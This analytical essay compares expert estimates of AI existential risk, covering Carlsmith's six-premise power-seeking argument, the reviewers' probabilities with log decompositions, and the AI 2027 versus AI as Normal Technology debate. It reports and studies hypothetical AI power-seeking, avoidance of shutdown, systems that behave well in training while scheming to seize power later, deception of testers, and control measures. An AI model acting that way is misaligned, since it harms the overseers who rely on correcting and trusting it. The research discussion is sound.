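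Some of the disagreement may still come from people having different systems in mind. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that large language models have no objectives of their own. Another said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. These two may not disagree, since the first was describing existing systems and the second may have been thinking of later ones. The phrase "sufficiently advanced" in the statement about self-preservation is also vague. If no system ever develops such drives, someone who believes the statement can always say that none was advanced enough. Specifying a date and a level of ability would fix both problems.

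Most of the reasons people gave Gates for their doubts were predictions. Gates also asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of 91 people with a recorded view, 55 agreed at some point that they would. The most common objections were that developers would not design a system's objective in a way that caused the problem, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also expected AI to remain a tool. These are claims about what companies will build and how well they will supervise it, and no definition of intelligence can show whether they are true.

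A definition can exclude part of what that forecast covers. Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument the next section covers, includes the ability to plan as an agent in his description of the systems that worry him. Someone who expects only tools must then dispute whether developers will build such systems, rather than simply say that AI doesn't plan as an agent.

### Catastrophe without a superintelligence

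An older survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, published in 2021, suggests that specialists were worried about a much wider range of disasters than a superintelligence taking over the world. If so, rejecting that scenario is not enough reason to dismiss their estimates of AI risk.

In August 2020 they sent it to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe had happened because of AI, then estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one responsible:

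- A single system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The survey called this scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all control of the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
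- Developments in AI make a war between people worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Suppose someone put the overall risk at a hypothetical 20% and attributed 12.5% of that risk to the superintelligence scenario. If they then decided that this scenario was impossible and left the risk from the others unchanged, their overall estimate would fall only to 17.5%.

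Half of the respondents gave the superintelligence scenario a probability between 5% and 20%, but at least one gave it 70% or more, and that person's estimate of AI risk would depend heavily on it. The scenario is much narrower than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which might well include a group of AI systems that could wipe out humanity. It requires one system, a rapid rise and hostile goals, so a low probability may reflect doubts about any of these.

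War and misuse are the clearest cases of disasters that could happen without AI having goals of its own. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%, which leaves about half for war, misuse and everything else. Someone who came to expect AI systems to be only tools might cut their estimate of the risk by about half, or by less if some of the "other scenarios" also involved tools. That would explain a twofold gap between two estimates, but the gap in the adversarial collaboration was more than a hundredfold.

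The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things as a catastrophe. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, even one that happened because they used AI too little. When the concerned participants in 2023 considered only extinction, they thought AI was far more likely to cause it intentionally than people were to cause it by misusing AI. If they changed their minds about agency, they could drop most of their estimate of the risk. The dispute over tools and agents therefore matters more for some kinds of catastrophe than for others.

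## Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) answers six questions separately, including whether developers will build AI agents, and combines the answers into one estimate. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Open Philanthropy also invited other people to give their own probabilities for each question. Because they answered the same questions about the same kind of system, readers can calculate where their estimates diverge.

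### A replacement for "superintelligence"

Carlsmith tries not to let his argument depend on the word "intelligence". He uses it loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says anyone who dislikes the word can substitute that list. He says he doesn't mean anything as broad as "achieving objectives", which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. He also avoids "AGI", which he thinks sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing". He quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but doesn't think the danger requires a system that capable.

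His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

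The Go program AlphaGo is an agentic planner in this sense, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to further some objective.

This standard is lower than superintelligence. Carlsmith was looking for conditions a system must meet to be dangerous, and he accepts that some APS systems would be too weak to threaten anyone. The low standard makes it easier to believe that such systems will be built, but harder to believe that they will then defeat humanity.

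### The six premises

Each premise is a claim about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
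4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this will escalate until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report gives no new figures for the separate premises.

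Carlsmith takes his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, and it is broader than the ones in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration. It covers any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it could include an event in which everybody survives but AI systems control the world.

Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of only 40%, even though he thinks it would be very hard to build an APS system that never sought power in unintended ways under any circumstances. Developers train systems on things they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Training can also produce a system that does well on a test while pursuing a different goal, much as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. But premise 3 covers only the situations a system will encounter. Developers may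 be able to limit its abilities and monitor it, and tests should expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them, unless the systems deceive the testers.

Carlsmith also expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger before a failure that costs $1 trillion. That is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a failure on that scale would be far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

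Carlsmith says his figures are unstable. His low and high estimates for the inputs give totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, two of them anonymous. The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which the next section covers. Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Leopold Aschenbrenner later wrote one of the warnings that Field used in her experiment.

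Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them wrote reviews, working alone at first and then discussing the questions as a team. The figures below are their medians from May 2023.

The table gives everyone's answers in percent. The "product" column shows the probabilities of the six premises multiplied together, and the last column shows each person's or group's own overall estimate.

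| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
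| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 1.7 (five premises) | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
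| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The table leaves out the other anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist who put the total below 0.001% but didn't answer premise 3 and may have misread premise 6.

The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest, largely because Thorstad's is about one in 4.5 million. Without his estimate and the computer scientist's, the individual reviewers' estimates still range from 0.4% to over 77%, a factor of about 190.

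Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but from nearly opposite beliefs. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but expected serious failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer thought the systems were very likely and would be hard to align, but expected warning shots to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. If APS systems appeared tomorrow, Wallace would have reason to become far more worried, while the engineer's estimate would hardly change.

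### Dividing a gap among the premises

When estimates are products, logarithms show how much each premise contributes to the gap between them. If A and B give total probabilities P_A and P_B, and p_A,i and p_B,i are their answers to premise i, then:

ln(P_A ÷ P_B) = the sum of ln(p_A,i ÷ p_B,i) over all the premises

Each premise's share of the gap is its own logarithm divided by the total. Here is the calculation for Soares and Carlsmith.

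| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 85% | 65% | 1.31 | 0.27 | 10% |
| Incentives | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 0.22 | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 31% |
| High-impact failures | 95% | 65% | 1.46 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 0.87 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
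| All six | 69% | 5.1% | 13.4 | 2.60 | 100% |

Half of the gap comes from the last three premises, which concern what happens after deployment, and nearly a third comes from alignment difficulty. Timelines account for only a tenth, partly because both men thought APS systems were likely by 2070.

The comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters looks very different.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
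|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.21 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.12 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.37 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.60 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.00 | 2.08 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 0.87 | 27% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 24.6 | 3.20 | 100% |

A negative share means that the premise narrows the gap. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They thought that developers would probably build APS systems and find them hard to align, but that people would almost certainly stay in charge. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration held a similar view.

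The individual reviewers with low risk estimates differ from Carlsmith in other ways. Alignment difficulty accounts for 39% of the gap between him and Garfinkel, and timelines for 30%. The gap between him and Thorstad is much larger. Alignment difficulty accounts for 48% of it, and disempowerment for 35%.

A few pairs could be misleading, but the same method also works for a group. A premise's share then depends on how closely the reviewers' answers to it rise and fall with their totals (the covariance of the two logarithms, divided by the variance of the total). Nine reviewers other than Thorstad answered every premise. For them, disempowerment and alignment difficulty each account for about 24% of the variation, timelines for 19%, high-impact failures for 18%, catastrophe for 10%, and strong incentives to build agents for 4%. These shares are rough because they come from only nine people,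 but no single premise explains the disagreement, and the incentives premise explains very little of it.

That last result may seem to conflict with Field's survey, in which experts who expected AI to remain a tool tended to be less concerned. Thorstad is the only reviewer who put the probability of strong incentives below 50%. The others mostly expected the incentives and argued about whether the resulting agents would seek power and whether people could stop them.

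### How hard is it to train away a desire for power?

Garfinkel explains his 15% estimate for alignment difficulty in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He accepts the instrumental convergence claim that, for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would include harmful ways of gaining power. But developers don't pick objectives at random, and he sees no good reason to think that a system trained by people will usually seek power if its training goes slightly wrong.

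He imagines developers training an AI to avoid both violence and fire exits. They punish many kinds of violence, but the training building has only one fire exit, so the AI learns to avoid that door and no others. In a new building, it walks through a fire exit but still harms nobody. The developers failed to give it exactly the objectives they intended, but this failure didn't lead it to seek power.

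Carlsmith replied that this was a useful example and that training a strong aversion to power-seeking might work, but he wasn't sure the aversion would survive as systems became more capable. He was more worried about a system that behaves well during training because it plans to seize power later. Rewarding its good behaviour would reinforce the scheming behind it.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the same premise a 90% probability. He thought the premise required only that alignment take longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and someone recklessly deploying one, not that alignment be extraordinarily hard. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to a programmer hoping that new code would have no bugs. Carlsmith expected developers to spend years working with APS systems, learning from their failures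 and getting help from weaker AI, before they faced the most dangerous systems.

Thorstad's 0.1% is the most extreme estimate for premise 3. In his review, he asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he has since developed this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). He argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. If he is right, nobody should be confident that misaligned systems will seek power. But a claim can be true even if nobody has a good argument for it, so his objection alone doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

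These disagreements are all about how trained systems will behave and how much time developers will have. The concerned group's strongest cruxes in the 2023 collaboration were also about alignment.

### Would people learn from a disaster?

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about what would happen once AI systems started to cause harm. Soares thought few systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he didn't expect many warnings. If one came, he expected people to fail to act on it. He wrote that COVID-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he was willing to bet that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

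Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but pointed to nuclear power, where much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had a large effect. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, countries might ban research and might threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. According to a summary of his reply, Soares agreed that this particular disaster might change things but thought a system was unlikely to be just capable enough to cause it.

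The two men disagreed about the capabilities of future systems and the competence of governments, and these steps of the argument account for about half of the gap between their estimates.

### Did everyone have the same systems in mind?

The report gave all reviewers the same definition of the systems it covers. This would rule out different ideas of superintelligence as an explanation for the range of answers if every reviewer had used the definition as written, but some read it differently or replaced it.

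The term "strategic awareness" caused the most obvious trouble. One superforecaster gave a separate set of forecasts for each of two readings of the term, and the published figures are averages of the two sets. Lifland and Thorstad both wanted a clearer account of what strategic awareness required.

Garfinkel used "planning" differently from Carlsmith. For Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses a simulation to improve its general way of responding to situations. Carlsmith counts any system that chooses its actions by predicting their effects. So Garfinkel thought that a simple neural network could not plan once its training was over, while Carlsmith thought it could.

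Part of this dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense. If Carlsmith and Garfinkel called the two activities planning₁ and planning₂, they might agree about which systems do which. The difference doesn't seem to have affected their estimates for premise 2, which were both 80%. It may have affected their estimates for premise 3, since Garfinkel says his view of planning may help explain why some arguments convince him less. But his fire exit example doesn't depend on the word "planning", because people who agreed on its meaning could still disagree about whether training against violence would carry over to new situations.

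Garfinkel also worried that "agentic planner with objectives" makes readers picture a ruthless schemer. A person who spends most days at home playing video games makes plans, has objectives and understands power, but threatens nobody. Carlsmith agreed that such a person fits the description, but thought the hard part would be building a system that is just as harmless and also outperforms people at science, strategy and hacking.

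Soares openly substituted his own idea of an AI worth worrying about, one capable of the long, deep reasoning needed for what he called the "Scary Stuff", such as designing microscopic machines that could kill everyone. He acknowledged that this might create some of the apparent disagreement. Someone picturing such a system will naturally give a higher probability that it defeats humanity than someone picturing the weakest APS system.

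This makes the shares in the tables less reliable, because a reviewer who pictures stronger systems moves some of the disagreement from one premise to another. It affects the totals less because, as Carlsmith points out, the overall probability that humanity permanently loses power by 2070 is less ambiguous than the individual premises. Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5% are both estimates of that kind of outcome, and they differ by a factor of 15 whatever either of them means by an APS system.

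Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the 80% they gave APS systems. If AGI did arrive by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Their overall estimate of 1% for APS systems implies about a 1.25% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems are possible by then. The later deadline in the AGI question probably explains some of the difference, but the choice of threshold may also have affected how much of their doubt was about whether the AI would arrive and how much was about whether it would be dangerous, as it did in the tournament's follow-up survey.

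The term "disempowerment" may be a bigger problem. Garfinkel found the report's description of it fuzzy and wasn't sure whether it covered a gradual takeover by human minds emulated on computers. Carlsmith called it an edge case if such a takeover happened through voluntary trade that most people would have rejected on reflection.

People who agree about what would happen can still disagree about whether it would be bad. Aschenbrenner gave premise 6 only 50%, partly because he thought the values of a system people had failed to correct might be better than human ones. Tarsney thought that if AI systems disempowered humanity, it might be because people had wrongly refused to give them power. Carlsmith considers premise 6 largely a matter of ethics and is reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had given it his 95% instead of 40%, the product of their probabilities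 would have been about 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving every premise about 50%, three premises give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided the question. People may also underestimate the later premises because they fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If the first few steps of a disaster happened as predicted, the later ones should look much more likely.

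Like Teshi in the 2023 collaboration, he pointed out that one could multiply the conditions for survival instead. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts, and that it is right to multiply the probabilities of those parts. One example is the prediction that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least three separate parts: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it and die. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy alignment problem in less than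 20 years.

The reviewers' estimates roughly indicate the size of the effect. Soares put the risk at 77% using a three-premise version of the argument and 69% using six premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough comparison.

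The effect is also uneven, because extra steps hardly lower the total for someone who gives nearly every premise 95% but lower it a lot for someone who gives most of them 40%. Splitting the question can therefore exaggerate the ratio between the worried and the unworried. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25 times the superforecasters' product but only about five times their overall estimate. A factor of five is large, but far too small to explain the factor of 190 among the reviewers.

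Using fewer premises doesn't change the main result for Soares and Carlsmith either. In the short version, Carlsmith gave 65% to the arrival of APS systems, 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%. The arrival of APS systems accounts for 9% of the gap between their overall estimates, the difficulty of alignment for 35%, and the chance of catastrophe for 55%.

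Some reviewers wanted a different framework. The anonymous software engineer asked for a simpler argument with less precision. Lifland thought Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He argued that asking only how to avoid a catastrophe makes it easy to forget that many companies and governments would all have to keep avoiding one. He also thought the six premises missed some disasters, such as one caused by a system that never looked attractive to deploy. He estimated a 30% chance of the scenario in the report and a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI, so by his figures the framework leaves out between a seventh and a quarter of the risk.

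## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology compared by their authors

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's most worried reviewers, later wrote AI 2027 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, and published it in April 2025. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents in this scenario become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. Two weeks after AI 2027 came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and instead expect it to change the world over decades, with people in control throughout.

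The two teams have since debated in public, replied to each other in writing and signed a joint statement that defines their most disputed term. Narayanan and Kapoor have not put a number on the risk, so the gap between the teams' risk estimates cannot be measured. But the exchange shows what the teams still argued about after agreeing on a definition.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor write about power

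Narayanan and Kapoor think the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have made it harder to reason about advanced AI. They object to the popular picture that puts animals, people and future machines on a single scale, arguing that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure it in one dimension. They also think the thing to worry about is a machine's power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than its place on such a scale.

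Their main example is human history. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

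*AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, develops the distinction between capability and power. Capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, is a property of the AI system, while power depends on the environment in which people let the system operate. The essay illustrates the distinction with Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that someone has to grant.

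In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Legg and Hutter could reply that their measure covers a wide range of environments, and a president holds office in very few of them. But the example shows how easily a definition based on achieving goals can count the power of someone's position as part of their intelligence.

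Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as a two-step chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on stopping the first step and rely on alignment to make very powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that much power.

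### Slow diffusion and ordinary controls

AI as Normal Technology predicts that advances in AI will take effect slowly, because a new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change around it. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand their trials on real roads. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

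Errors also slow the adoption of AI. A tool that the company Epic built to detect sepsis seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor list audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and "least privilege" (giving a system access only to what its task requires) as ways to control AI. They don't think safety depends on either extreme of giving AI good values or having a person approve its every decision. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They also think companies will want these controls because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, though they want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

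AI as Normal Technology leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. This is a large omission in a debate about catastrophe, and AI 2027 counts the military among the three users of AI that matter most.

### Should policy use risk probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on probability estimates like those in the earlier sections. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply by the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, quotes their argument at length. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities based on either a record of similar events, such as the car accident data insurers use to set prices, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so they regard the estimates as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

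"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. Asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and further measurements resolved the question. The essay argues that nuclear war is not a speculative risk, because the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

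The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war are hardly better grounded than estimates of AI risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two skilled groups elsewhere gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. The project accepts that AI risk is harder to estimate, but sees this as only a difference of degree. It also compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who, in early March 2020, thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

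That comparison is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of measure they favour: protecting democratic institutions, building technical and policy capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume AI stays under human control. Only the last kind depends on their forecast being right.

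Their objection implies that risk estimates may also vary because people are guessing. But guessing doesn't explain why one group's estimates are consistently higher than another's, as the AI experts' were in the 2022 tournament.

### From automated research to loss of control

AI 2027 describes its milestones by comparing AI with people. The most important is AI that can do all of AI research. Its authors expect this to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at some point in the two to ten years after their 2025 reply. In their forecast, this leads to AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, and then to superintelligence. They stress that the forecast doesn't require a sudden jump, since growth can be continuous and still very fast.

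They consider "intelligence" a vague term for close comparisons but a useful one for large differences. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone predicting what Mozart or the shrew would do needs to know that. They also cite a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. It may be hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Garfinkel was one of Carlsmith's least worried reviewers, putting the risk of catastrophe at 0.4%, so someone can find the idea of superintelligence coherent and still think catastrophe unlikely.

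The AI Futures Project doesn't think slow adoption by hospitals or factories will delay the process much. In its scenario, the users that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and can use their latest models immediately. Once they have superintelligence, it can help them overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

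It also argues that the outside world may limit learning less strictly than Narayanan and Kapoor think. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because AI has learned inefficiently from data. If AI becomes better at learning from few examples, it will need fewer trials.

The last step is loss of control. Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which of their own systems they can trust, that attackers have limited resources, and that the legal order will survive the attack. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three. The AI Futures Project compares alignment to a spy agency checking that its employees aren't working for the enemy, which the agency has to do even if it has good locks.

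The AI 2027 authors agree that controls can work on AI systems close to human level even if those systems are not aligned. In their scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. So the two sides disagree about whether such controls are enough largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

### Where the two sides talked past each other

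People in the exchange clearly use the same words differently in two cases. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 authors, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have given people the best possible forecasting ability.

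Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They had never meant a biological limit, because they count the use of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. They wrote that even after reading Alexander's reply several times, they couldn't tell exactly where they disagreed with him.

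Chalmers's numbered terms would have helped, with ability₁ meaning what people can do unaided and ability₂ meaning what they can do with the best available tools. Alexander's point about evolution concerns ability₁, while the prediction concerns ability₂. Alexander also argued that better methods keep raising the best human performance, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that central to their own view.

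Once the terms are separated, the two sides are close on forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think expert teams with simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as possible, because extra computation improves forecasting much less than it improves chess play. The AI Futures Project thinks there is some room for improvement, but perhaps not much. On persuasion, it likewise sees no reason to assume that the most charismatic people so far have reached the limit.

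The other confusion is over how quickly people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project mostly counts users, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at how much people use AI and for what. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They also point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

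If both sides stopped using the word "adoption", they could accept most of each other's figures. They would still disagree about which figures matter, because the AI Futures Project thinks a single conversation with an AI can shape an important decision.

### What both sides signed

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre. They looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, drafted a statement of what they agreed on, and the others revised it. The statement appeared in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

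They define "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI but less strict than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to greatly exceed the best humans.

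The table lists the eleven points of agreement, the kind of question each mainly concerns, and what the signatories still dispute.

| Point of agreement | Kind of question | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology and mostly a tool | Agency | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Definition | Whether anyone will build it that soon |
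| 3. AI will soon reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks | Timelines | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then | Timelines | Whether such failures will last up to ten years or much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Power | How much more it could matter |
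| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Alignment difficulty | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Response | Whether people should ever hand these over |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Response | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Response | Nothing stated |
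| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Response | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret "intelligence explosion" would be dangerous | Response | Whether self-improvement can cause such an explosion |

The AI 2027 authors are more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but on point 7 they are more open to giving it important responsibilities. They think this may eventually make sense, once developers have rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the jobs of controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

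The two sides could agree on a long list of policies more easily because the list leaves out drastic ones. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that AI safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open-source models. The joint statement takes no position on either. The two sides' agreement on audits is therefore weak evidence of whether they would agree on a pause.

### What the shared definition settled

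The definition did remove one misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect machines as able as top humans to have fairly ordinary effects, though someone who knew only the title *AI as Normal Technology* might think they do. They usually argue that when AI automates a task, people move to tasks that it can't do. That argument would no longer work for strong AGI, which would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks. They accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys such systems within the next decade.

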